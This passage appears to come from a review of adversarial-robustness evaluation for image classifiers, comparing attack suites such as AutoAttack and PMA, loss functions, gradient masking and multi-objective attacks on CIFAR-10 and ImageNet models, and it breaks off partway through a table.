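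Nine targeted runs of APGD with DLR beat five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, although they took almost twice as many steps. On MNIST the untargeted runs usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for choosing such different attacks. Any single attack can fail badly on a particular model, and two attacks with similar scores may break different images. Their results show both effects. This table lists robust accuracies, with each network named after its first author.

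| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019, CIFAR-10 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang 2019, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao 2020, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry 2018, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the Xiao network, FAB didn't break any images, while Square Attack did better than all three attacks that use gradients. Across all the models, targeted APGD was at most about 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, compared with 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

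However, the full suite usually lowers robust accuracy barely more than its best single attack does. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255, the median difference was 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000. It was more than one point on only four models. On all four, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy more than 20 points higher than the full suite did. AutoAttack is therefore useful mostly because it protects against picking the wrong attack.

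Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper on 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a search that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

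RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models. It also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, because someone may have found a stronger attack. The *RobustBench* paper invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, so that new defences don't overfit to AutoAttack.

### Coverage depends on the attacks tried so far

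A suite's coverage is the share of known breakable inputs that it breaks:

```
coverage = inputs the suite breaks / inputs that any attack tried so far breaks
```

Both counts exclude inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Wang and colleagues (2023) classifies 9,244 of 10,000 clean test images correctly. In tests by Xie and colleagues, 17 attacks together broke 2,524 of those 9,244. APGD with cross-entropy broke 2,225 of the 2,524, so its coverage was 88%.

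The denominator should be the number of images that some allowed perturbation could make the model misclassify, but nobody knows that number. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) point out in *HO-FMN* that finding it would take an exhaustive search or a formal proof, both of which need too much computation to be practical.

If the Wang network's true robust accuracy were 65%, it would have 2,744 breakable images, and APGD with cross-entropy would have found 81% of them. The 17 attacks would have found 92%, even though their measured coverage is 100% by definition. A suite's measured coverage can also fall when a new attack outside the suite finds more errors. Measured coverage is useful for comparing attacks, but it can't show that an evaluation is complete.

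### Seventeen attacks in a row

Xie and colleagues used the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench to test how quickly further attacks stop helping. They started with PMA, their two-stage attack on the probability margin, and added 16 other attacks one at a time, including PGD and APGD with several losses, targeted versions of APGD, an alternating attack and FAB.

On nine of the ten models, the 17 attacks together left robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack did. The difference was 0.99 points on the tenth, a mixed classifier, which combines the outputs of more than one network.

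The next table shows how many points each group of attacks took off robust accuracy, in the order Xie and colleagues added them.

| Attacks added to PMA | Mean of nine models | Mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and APGD with the probability margin | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Targeted APGD with the probability margin | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Margin decomposition, the attack PMA came from | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| The remaining twelve | 0.03 | 0.51 |
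| All sixteen | 0.16 | 1.36 |

On the nine ordinary models, the last twelve attacks together broke about three more images in 10,000. PGD with cross-entropy added nothing on eight of the nine and one image on the other. This is expected because PMA's first stage already takes the same steps as an attack on cross-entropy. FAB came last and added nothing on any model.

On the mixed classifier, 12 of the 16 added attacks found new errors, including several of the last ones added, so its robust accuracy of 67.07% is probably still too high. For the other nine models, the estimate had nearly stopped changing by the end. This is reassuring, but it might only mean that the attacks miss the same errors, since 16 of the 17 are variants of projected gradient steps and the suite has no gradient-free method such as Square Attack.

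These gains depend on the order of the attacks, because an attack gets credit only for images that no earlier attack broke. They therefore don't show that each attack contributes something unique. Targeted APGD with DLR came fifteenth and added at most 0.04 points on the nine ordinary models, but it added 0.05 to 0.23 points when Xie and colleagues paired it directly with PMA.

The experiment also doesn't compare the suite with 17 runs of PMA itself from different random starts, which would be a useful control. Some of the 0.16 points might come from repetition alone, since four extra restarts improved the cross-entropy attack by about as much in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But PMA leaves fewer errors to find than cross-entropy does, so restarts would probably help it less.

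### The best partner

If an evaluator can run only one more attack after PMA, the best choice is targeted APGD. On the nine ordinary models, its DLR version provided about 70% of the gain from all sixteen extra attacks. On the mixed classifier, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.52 points, a little under 40% of the total gain.

Xie and colleagues also tried targeted APGD with the margin and the probability margin. The three versions gave results within 0.06 points of each other on every model, so the choice among these three losses hardly matters once an attack tries each wrong class in turn. The targeted runs probably help because they explore classes that PMA did not explore. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted uses the same idea.

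The pair takes about 1,000 steps per image (100 for PMA and 900 for the nine targets). It beat AutoAttack by 0.02 to 0.15 points on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and took a quarter of the running time. The small margins mean that AutoAttack missed few of the errors the pair found on these models.

A second attack that takes less compute can be enough on an unusual model. On the mixed classifier, PMA left 68.43% robust accuracy and the alternating attack left 68.98%. Together they needed only two runs of 100 steps to leave 67.96%, below AutoAttack's 68.06%. Adding PGD with cross-entropy to PMA instead lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 points. The alternating attack helped more because it broke images that PMA missed, even though it was weaker on its own.

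### One network, many attacks

Several papers have tested the Wang network from the coverage example, a WideResNet-28-10, so their attacks can be compared directly. Xie and colleagues and Guo and colleagues almost certainly used the same checkpoint, because both took their models from RobustBench and got similar results for a single run of APGD with cross-entropy, at 70.19% with 100 steps and 70.28% with 50.

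In this table, Guo and colleagues measured MOS-8 and the union of 40 runs, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured Variant A+. The other figures come from Xie and colleagues.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy (%) | Coverage, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 70.19 | 88.2 |
| PGD with the margin | 100 | 68.22 | 96.0 |
| MOS-8, five copies | 250 | 67.51 | 98.8 |
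| PGD, alternating losses | 100 | 67.46 | 99.0 |
| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44 | 99.0 |
| 40 APGD runs with eight losses | 2,000 | 67.33 | 99.5 |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33 | 99.5 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 67.31 | 99.6 |
| PMA and targeted APGD | 1,000 | 67.20 | 100 |
| Union of 17 attacks | about 4,100 | 67.20 | 100 |

The coverage figures use the 2,524 images that the 17 attacks broke. They are upper limits because some of the other attacks may have broken images outside that group, which would make the number of known breakable images larger. The step counts are also maximums, since a suite can skip images that an earlier member has already broken. (Xie and colleagues count 4,900 steps for AutoAttack, which doesn't match its published settings.)

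Replacing cross-entropy with the margin accounts for about two thirds of the drop in robust accuracy from the top of the table to the bottom. After that, a better search lowers accuracy as much as adding more losses does. One 100-step run of PMA gives the same robust accuracy as 40 runs with eight losses, which use twenty times as many steps. The pair of attacks at the bottom of the table does as well as all 17, so the other 15 add nothing to these two. The first 14 attacks had lowered robust accuracy only to 67.24% before Xie and colleagues added targeted APGD with DLR.

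The results from MOS-8 downwards differ by at most 0.31 points, or 31 of the 10,000 test images. Each of those images is a real error, so the difference matters to anyone who wants to find as many errors as possible. But it is small compared with the sampling uncertainty. For a robust accuracy near 67%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points either way. A more thorough suite would therefore add little to our estimate of how this network would do on new photographs.

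### Searching for a suite

Croce and Hein chose the attacks in AutoAttack by hand. Other researchers have tried to automate this choice, either once for many models or separately for each model.

An early example is Composite Adversarial Attack, which Mao and colleagues published in 2021. It searches for a chain of attacks that has a high success rate and takes few steps. These are different goals, so the method is multi-objective in the second sense. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) points out that users of Composite Adversarial Attack have to choose the length of the chain and how to weigh the two goals. The paper's method, AutoAE, avoids those choices. It builds a suite from the kinds of attack in AutoAttack and divides the steps among them.

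The name Adaptive AutoAttack refers to two different methods. The first, from *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searches over attacks and losses to assemble a new combination for each defence. Mura and colleagues object that it wastes computation on poor candidates and doesn't tune the settings of the attacks it tries. The second, from 2022, makes AutoAttack faster by choosing better starting directions and discarding some images. When Xie and colleagues limited this second method to 100 steps on the Wang network, it left 68.49% robust accuracy, compared with 67.33% for PMA.

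Mura and colleagues tune a single attack instead of adding more. For each model, they test 12 combinations of a loss, an optimiser and a step-size schedule, and tune each combination's settings over 32 trials. The best combination used the DLR loss on all nine CIFAR-10 models and the margin loss on two of the three ImageNet models. The tuned attacks beat the better of APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. But tuning one combination took about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, while running the attack once took 7.5 seconds, so an evaluator could run many extra attacks in the time tuning takes.

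### The attack frontier

All these comparisons depend on which attacks the evaluator includes. *AttackBench* (2024) makes this explicit by scoring each attack against the best result from a stated pool. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to an input that fools the model and so give robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

For each image, the attack frontier takes the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. The resulting curve of robust accuracy is the lowest that the pool can produce. AttackBench then measures how close a single attack comes to it:

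```
optimality index = ( A × E − area under the attack's curve )
                 / ( A × E − area under the frontier )
```

A is the model's accuracy on clean images, and E is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The numerator adds up the share of images the attack breaks across all budgets from 0 to E, and the denominator does the same for the frontier. The index is therefore coverage pooled over many budgets instead of measured at one.

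Suppose two attacks find these smallest changes for three images, all of which the model originally classified correctly.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Optimality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Attack Q | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Frontier | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The two attacks have the same score, but running both reaches the frontier. You can't see this from a ranking of individual attacks. AttackBench also gives every attack the same number of queries, although some make nearly all their progress quite early.

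### Dividing a limited number of queries

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) uses the index to build whole suites of attacks. Its pool contains seven minimum-norm methods, including a new version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Every method can also run against nine target classes, and five of the seven can run from five random starts.

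They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and then divide a fixed total among the attacks:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider each way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the average index on 17 training models, and divide that by the number of queries it would add.
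4. Make the change with the highest result, and repeat until the total runs out or nothing helps.

This greedy procedure may miss the best suite because it never takes queries away from an attack. But each larger suite contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries per image and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

The procedure chose both the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, at all three query limits. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. The procedure could have dropped either version, so this is good evidence that the two losses find partly different errors. However, it also used many queries to repeat the same attacks. In the L∞ suite with 12,000 queries, it gave 700 queries to the first run of each version and a total of 6,000 to their extra random starts.

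Targeted runs got only 100 queries in that suite, even though targeted APGD was the best partner in Xie and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different pools and different measures of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but nobody has explained the difference.

Scionis and colleagues tested the suites on 13 models that the procedure had not used, with 1,000 images per model. The index on these models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the training models. This table compares the 12,000-query suites with AutoAttack.

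| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | At least as strong at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is the most impressive, because the 4,000-query suite already matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 models. In the usual L∞ test at one fixed budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. It also used fewer queries, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the model. It uses the fewest on weak models, where the first attack succeeds on almost every image and leaves few for the others.

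The comparison of indices is also less precise than the comparison at the standard budget. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. On the L∞ norm, many scores differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so this approximation could affect which suite ranks higher.

Extra queries brought diminishing returns here too. Tripling the total from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average index on the held-out models from 97.8% to 98.9% for L1, and from 99.3% to 99.6% for L∞. These figures are high partly because the formula includes large budgets at which almost any attack succeeds.

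An evaluator may not need the full 12,000 queries to reject a weak defence. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve is lower after 4,000 queries than an established model's is after 12,000, it will stay lower. Scionis and colleagues give an L∞ example in which one CIFAR-10 model falls below another at every budget after a third of the queries.

Other comparisons depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten different L2 budgets, 17 changed rank by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places across the L∞ budgets. The norm matters even more for some models. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first overall for L∞ was in the bottom half for L0, L1 and L2.

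## What does disagreement between losses say about a model?

When two losses give different robust accuracies for the same model, the higher figure overestimates the model's robustness. If robust accuracy is 67% under one loss and 60% under another, the first attack missed errors on at least 7% of the images. The gap alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be any of several faults that need different repairs. Two losses can also give similar accuracies while both miss most of the errors, as happened with a group of defences from 2019 and 2020.

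The cause of a disagreement depends on which losses disagree. A gap between the margin loss and DLR must come from the search, since a perfect search with either loss would find the same errors. Across the 43 models on which Croce and Hein compared the losses, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR. A gap involving cross-entropy may also come from the loss itself, because the input that maximizes cross-entropy need not be misclassified.

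### Saturated probabilities

Cross-entropy fails most severely on extremely confident models, where its gradient rounds to zero. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. Once the true class leads the others by about 17 logits, its probability reaches that range, and cross-entropy stops lowering the true class's logit. At a lead of around 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero.

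*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* includes a clear case, a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. Croce and Hein first showed on this defence that dividing the logits by a constant makes the attack effective again.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12 |
| GAMA-PGD | 79.69 |
| DLR | 45.10 |
| Margin | 40.07 |
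| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 40.12 |
| AutoAttack | 39.77 |

The two cross-entropy attacks differ only in the scale of the logits, so that scale accounts for nearly all of the 39-point gap. Combining losses doesn't help if they share a fault, as in GAMA-PGD, which computes both of its terms from the same saturated probabilities.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) proposes another remedy, an attack that keeps cross-entropy but removes the dependence on scale by using the angles between the network's last-layer features and its class weights.

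### Rounding error on ordinary models

The 2025 analysis claims more broadly that rounding error is a basic reason why cross-entropy overestimates robustness on ordinary models too. It builds on the MIFPE loss, which divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, so that this gap always equals 1. The paper's version recalculates, at every step, the gap that minimises a bound on the relative rounding error. On 15 CIFAR-10 models, it improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points.

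Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. On a network trained with TRADES, cross-entropy left 55.21% robust accuracy, the margin loss 53.94% and MIFPE 53.27%. The margin loss involves no exponentials and can't saturate, yet MIFPE lowered accuracy further.

Rescaling also changes which classes the attack pushes up. Suppose there are three classes, and the stronger wrong class is 1 logit ahead of the weaker one. MIFPE gives the weaker class 44% of the upward push when the true class leads by 4 logits, 12% when it leads by 0.5, and almost nothing when it leads by 0.1. MIFPE therefore begins by raising several wrong classes and ends by raising the strongest, much like an attack that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss. This may be why it scored so close to alternation in Xie and colleagues' tests.

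Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would distinguish between the two explanations. It would reduce the rounding error by a factor of about 500 million without changing the push on each class. If rounding error is the cause, the gain should appear without any rescaling.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a fault that also affects the margin loss, so extra precision wouldn't fix it. The margin is the sum of two terms, the largest wrong logit and the negative of the true logit. Their gradients may have opposite signs at a pixel, in which case the attack moves that pixel in the direction set by the larger gradient.

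Their toy example has one input number, two classes and a budget of 2 in either direction. Suppose that moving right lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1. The margin rises by 2 per unit, so the attack goes right until it reaches the limit at +2, where the model is still correct. An attack that followed only the wrong logit would have gone left and found the error at −2. The gradient is accurate, since moving right is at first the quickest way to raise the margin, but it leads to the wrong peak.

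The gradient imbalance ratio measures the problem in real networks. It uses only the pixels where the two gradients conflict, split into those where the true-class term has the larger gradient and those where the other term does. The size of the combined gradient is summed over each group, and the ratio is the larger total divided by the smaller.

Several defences had much higher ratios than a network with ordinary adversarial training. On four of them, 20 steps of PGD on the wrong logit alone broke more images than 20 steps on the full margin. On the adversarially trained network, using the wrong logit alone made the attack weaker, as expected.

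Their margin decomposition attack uses this result. It spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one term of the margin and the other 80 on the full margin, switching to the other term at each restart. Each stage starts with a large step size of 2ε, which shrinks to zero.

The later version of the paper tests 17 defences on CIFAR-10. On six of them, margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy at least 2 points further than the best of four earlier untargeted attacks. The next table gives robust accuracies for those six, using the paper's short names.

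| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Best earlier attack | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05 | 73.12 | 50.85 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| FeaScatter | 69.35 | 69.56 | 44.89 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral | 61.20 | 61.50 | 44.73 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Sense | 60.61 | 60.68 | 46.32 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| MMA | 47.96 | 48.10 | 46.39 | 43.82 | 41.51 |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36 | 50.15 | 19.36 | 17.32 | 16.55 |

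Margin decomposition's gains over the best earlier attack range from 2.04 to 6.41 points on the six defences. The 2-point threshold is arbitrary, and a seventh defence missed it by 0.04 points. AutoAttack was stronger than margin decomposition on all six, by 8.6 points on Adv-Interp. Margin decomposition also lost most of its advantage when the attacks tried each wrong class in turn, beating the matching DLR attack by at most 1.52 points and by less than 0.1 on most models. So the study is more useful as an explanation of why PGD fails on these defences than as evidence that evaluators needed a new attack.

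The best evidence about the cause comes from a training experiment. Three of the six defences use label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class less than full probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this shrinks the gradients of the wrong logits, so they trained the same kind of network with and without label smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
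|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's score under PGD by almost six points but didn't improve its robustness under the stronger attack. The imbalance ratio also rose. This is good evidence that label smoothing makes PGD overestimate robustness, but weaker evidence that imbalance is the reason, because smoothing also changes the network's probabilities in other ways. The ratio is also a poor predictor of how much PGD overestimates robustness. The defence MART had a higher ratio than Sense, but PGD's robustness estimate exceeded margin decomposition's by only 4 points for MART, compared with 21 for Sense.

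More search with the same loss hardly helped. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps left Adv-Interp at 70.70%. Ma and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients by querying the model at nearby points. Using the two-stage loss with SPSA raised its success rate on Adv-Interp from 24.8% to 40.3%. SPSA doesn't compute gradients through the network, so a faulty gradient calculation is unlikely to be the main problem.

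### Imbalance or switching?

Antoniou and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: margin decomposition works because it changes its loss partway through. Their attack alternates among cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. Each of these losses contains several logits, so imbalance should affect all three. With the same step-size schedule and no restarts, the alternating attack still beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.15 points on average.

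We can learn little about imbalanced models from this comparison, because none of the six affected defences was among the networks tested. The comparison may also have put margin decomposition at a disadvantage. The published algorithm begins its first run with minus the true logit, the term that dominates on the affected defences, and introduces the more useful term only in a second run. With five restarts, which should bring in both terms, the alternating attack still won on 12 of the 15 networks, so switching seems to be at least as good on ordinary robust networks.

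On the affected defences, the evidence favours imbalance. The 20-step attacks on the wrong logit beat attacks on the full margin without switching losses. Ma and colleagues also tested their attack on Adv-Interp without its second stage. Subtracting the published success rates from the network's clean accuracy gives 45.72% robust accuracy without that stage and 45.07% with it, against 73.05% for PGD. Nearly all of the improvement over PGD therefore came before the attack switched losses, though some of it may have come from the larger steps.

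A direct test would run these attacks on both groups of models, with the same starting points, number of steps and step sizes:

1. The full margin throughout.
2. The wrong logit throughout, which avoids the dominant term without switching.
3. The full margin with its two gradients rescaled to equal size, which restores the balance without switching.
4. Cross-entropy, then the margin, which switches but keeps the dominant term.

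If imbalance is the cause, the second and third attacks should do well on the affected defences and the fourth should do badly. If switching is the cause, the fourth should do best.

### The geometry-aware defence

A gap can change the ranking of defences, as it did for geometry-aware training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. It gives more weight to training images that are easy to attack. The Zhang network that Antoniou and colleagues tested was trained this way. The next table compares it with a network of the same architecture trained by Carmon and colleagues. Both networks were trained with extra images that had machine-made labels.

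| Robust accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Margin | Cross-entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-aware | 66.67 | 60.40 | 59.78 |
| Carmon 2019 | 62.09 | 60.86 | 60.00 |

The geometry-aware network leads by 4.6 points under cross-entropy but is slightly behind under the other two attacks. A better optimiser doesn't remove the gap between losses, since APGD left 66.37% accuracy with cross-entropy and 60.19% with DLR.

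The training method makes this result less surprising. For each training image, it counts how many of up to K steps of PGD the network survives. It calls this number κ and weights the image's loss by

```
weight = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2
```

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets a weight of almost 1. One that survives five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets 0.00005. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. Once an image resists ten steps of PGD, training therefore puts almost no weight on widening its margin, even if an attack with another loss would succeed. The main published tests also used PGD, so they relied on the same definition of a safe image as the training method. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is not equally effective against every attack.

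In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network without the extra images and looked for the weakness by rescaling its logits. Multiplying the logits by ten during the attack reduced robust accuracy from the published 53.76% to 43.89%, below the 46.73% published for ordinary adversarial training. On the network given ordinary adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack and left robust accuracy at 52.61%.

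They attribute this to gradient masking and say the larger scale restores a gradient that had faded. But a saturated model needs its logits divided, as the neural level sets case showed, and this one needed them multiplied. More likely, the network's probabilities are too flat. If there are ten classes and the strongest wrong class is 0.2 logits ahead of the other eight wrong classes, cross-entropy gives it only 13% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by ten raises that share to 48%, which makes cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss.

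A method that nearly stops training on an image once it seems safe would also be expected to produce flat probabilities. But this is an inference from the scaling result, and Hitaj and colleagues didn't try the margin loss or DLR on their retrained network. They note that running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered the network's accuracy, which suggests that the attack was moving in the wrong direction and not just running out of steps.

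### Checking whether the attack failed

Comparing losses is an indirect way to find a failed search. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six warning signs to check for in the search itself, each with a likely fault and a fix.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | A saturated or non-differentiable component | Approximate that component's derivative |
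| The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Randomness or a noisy loss | Average over many random copies |
| The attack finds an error but returns a later image that the model gets right | A coding mistake | Keep the best image found |
| The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Too few steps or a poor step size | Run longer or change the step size |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
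| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck in a bad region | Change the loss |

An evaluator checks the first two signs on a few images before running the attack and checks the rest afterward. The third sign was common. The PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the model. That mistake affects every loss, so comparing losses may not reveal it.

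The last sign, failure of an attack with no limit, is harder to interpret. Such an attack should always succeed because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models and found this failure on at least two of ten images for each model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But the failure doesn't show how many errors the attack missed within the normal budget. On the Carmon network, it appeared for four of ten images when APGD used cross-entropy, yet Croce and Hein's full suite found a robust accuracy only 2.2 points lower than the same attack did.

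### When the losses agree

Pintor and colleagues also repaired the attacks on several defences that earlier work had broken. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images for five of these defences, before and after the repairs.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99 | 0 | 1 | Saturated probabilities |
| Deep neural rejection | 2 | 20 | 3 | DLR's divisor is close to zero |
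| Detector from Yu and colleagues | 3 | 68 | 1 | The DLR attack doesn't get past the detector |
| k-winners-take-all | 35 | 28 | 9 | Noisy loss |
| Random input transformations | 12 | 12 | 0 | Randomness |

Either loss can produce the weaker attack. Cross-entropy fails against defensive distillation, while DLR fails against two other defences, including deep neural rejection. Deep neural rejection produces nearly equal scores far from the training data, so the division that protects DLR from rescaling makes it unstable. An evaluator who relied only on DLR would have overestimated the robustness of both defences.

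The last two rows show why agreement between losses is weak evidence of robustness. On k-winners-take-all, the two losses' estimates differ by 7 points, but the lower one is still 19 points too high. On random input transformations, both losses give the same estimate, and it is also wrong.

Agreement between losses was even more misleading on the defences with imbalanced gradients. Cross-entropy and the margin loss gave results within 0.3 points of each other on Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense, but AutoAttack's figures were 25 to 37 points lower. Pintor and colleagues' last warning sign might not have caught the problem either, because PGD succeeded on every image for all four defences when Ma and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation.

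## What changes when an attack has several goals to meet at once?

When one altered image has to meet several goals at once, the weight on each goal strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, better weighting raised the share of images that fooled all four models in a group from 28% to 38%. Against a single model, alternating between losses usually gains only about one percentage point. Some added goals help the search find errors, while others only keep the change to the image small.

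### What counts as success

A union of separate attacks doesn't help when one image has to fool every model in a group. The right objective depends on how the goals combine.

| Aim | What a perfect search should maximise |
|---|---|
| Fool every model in a group | The lowest margin among the models |
| Get at least one of a photograph's labels wrong | The highest margin among the labels |
| Get as many pixels wrong as possible | The number of pixels with a positive margin |

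(For a classifier that can give a photograph several labels, a label's margin is how far its score lies on the wrong side of the cut-off.)

These objectives are hard to optimize with gradients. The model with the lowest margin can change abruptly, and the gradient of the pixel count is zero almost everywhere, as with the 0-1 loss. Attackers therefore usually optimize a weighted sum of losses and adjust the weights during the attack.

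### A direction that improves every goal

Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, looks for a step that improves every goal. Anh Bui and colleagues applied it to attacks in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*. At each step, the attack computes one gradient g_i per goal and finds the weighted average with the shortest length:

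```
minimise over w:  length( w_1 × g_1 + ... + w_m × g_m )²
where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1
```

Suppose two goals have the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows how fast each loss rises along three possible directions.

| Direction | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Shortest average, weights 0.7 and 0.3: (0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
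| Signs of the shortest average: (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |

When an attack tries to raise two losses at once and weights their gradients equally, the longer gradient dominates the update, and the loss with the shorter gradient can fall. The attack can instead choose the weights that make the average gradient as short as possible. These weights favour the shorter gradient, and a small enough step along the resulting average raises both losses. The exception is when the shortest average is zero, in which case no direction improves every goal.

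The last row shows a problem for L∞ attacks, which usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry. This changes the direction of the step, and here it makes the second loss fall. Bui and colleagues used sign steps in their L∞ experiments, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply there.

### More weight on the hardest goal

Min-max weighting uses the size of each loss instead of its gradient. In the version from *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, the attack solves

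```
maximise over the perturbation:
    min over w of [ sum of w_i × L_i  +  (γ/2) × sum of (w_i − 1/m)² ]
```

The inner minimum puts more weight on the goals with the lowest losses, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards equality. For losses of 2 and 1, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 when γ = 3, and the lower loss gets all the weight when γ is 1 or less.

Min-max weighting makes sense only if a low loss means that the attack hasn't yet fooled the model. Cross-entropy can be lower for an error than for a correct prediction, so the weighting may favour a model that the image already fools. The margin loss avoids this problem. Across four network architectures, Bui and colleagues found that a higher margin loss went with a higher success rate, but they found no clear relationship for cross-entropy.

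### Wasted effort on goals already met

Neither method checks which goals the attack has already met. Once a model misclassifies an image, raising its loss further achieves nothing, but the attack may keep spending part of each step on it. Bui and colleagues' correction, Task Oriented MOO (multi-objective optimisation), penalises weight on those goals. Because the weights add up to 1, the penalty simplifies to

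```
penalty = sum of w_i² over met goals
          + ( sum of w_i over met goals )² / number of unmet goals
```

If an image fools three of four models, the penalty is 0.75 when the weights are equal and zero when the fourth model gets all the weight. The attack picks the weights that minimise the squared length of the averaged gradient plus λ times this penalty. A moderate λ leaves some weight on the fooled models so that they don't start classifying the image correctly again.

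Bui and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, all trained to resist PGD. Each attack took 100 steps with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled all four networks and the percentage that fooled each network, averaged across the four.

| Weighting | Cross-entropy: all four | Cross-entropy: average | Margin: all four | Margin: average |
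|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.21 | 48.34 | 26.37 | 41.13 |
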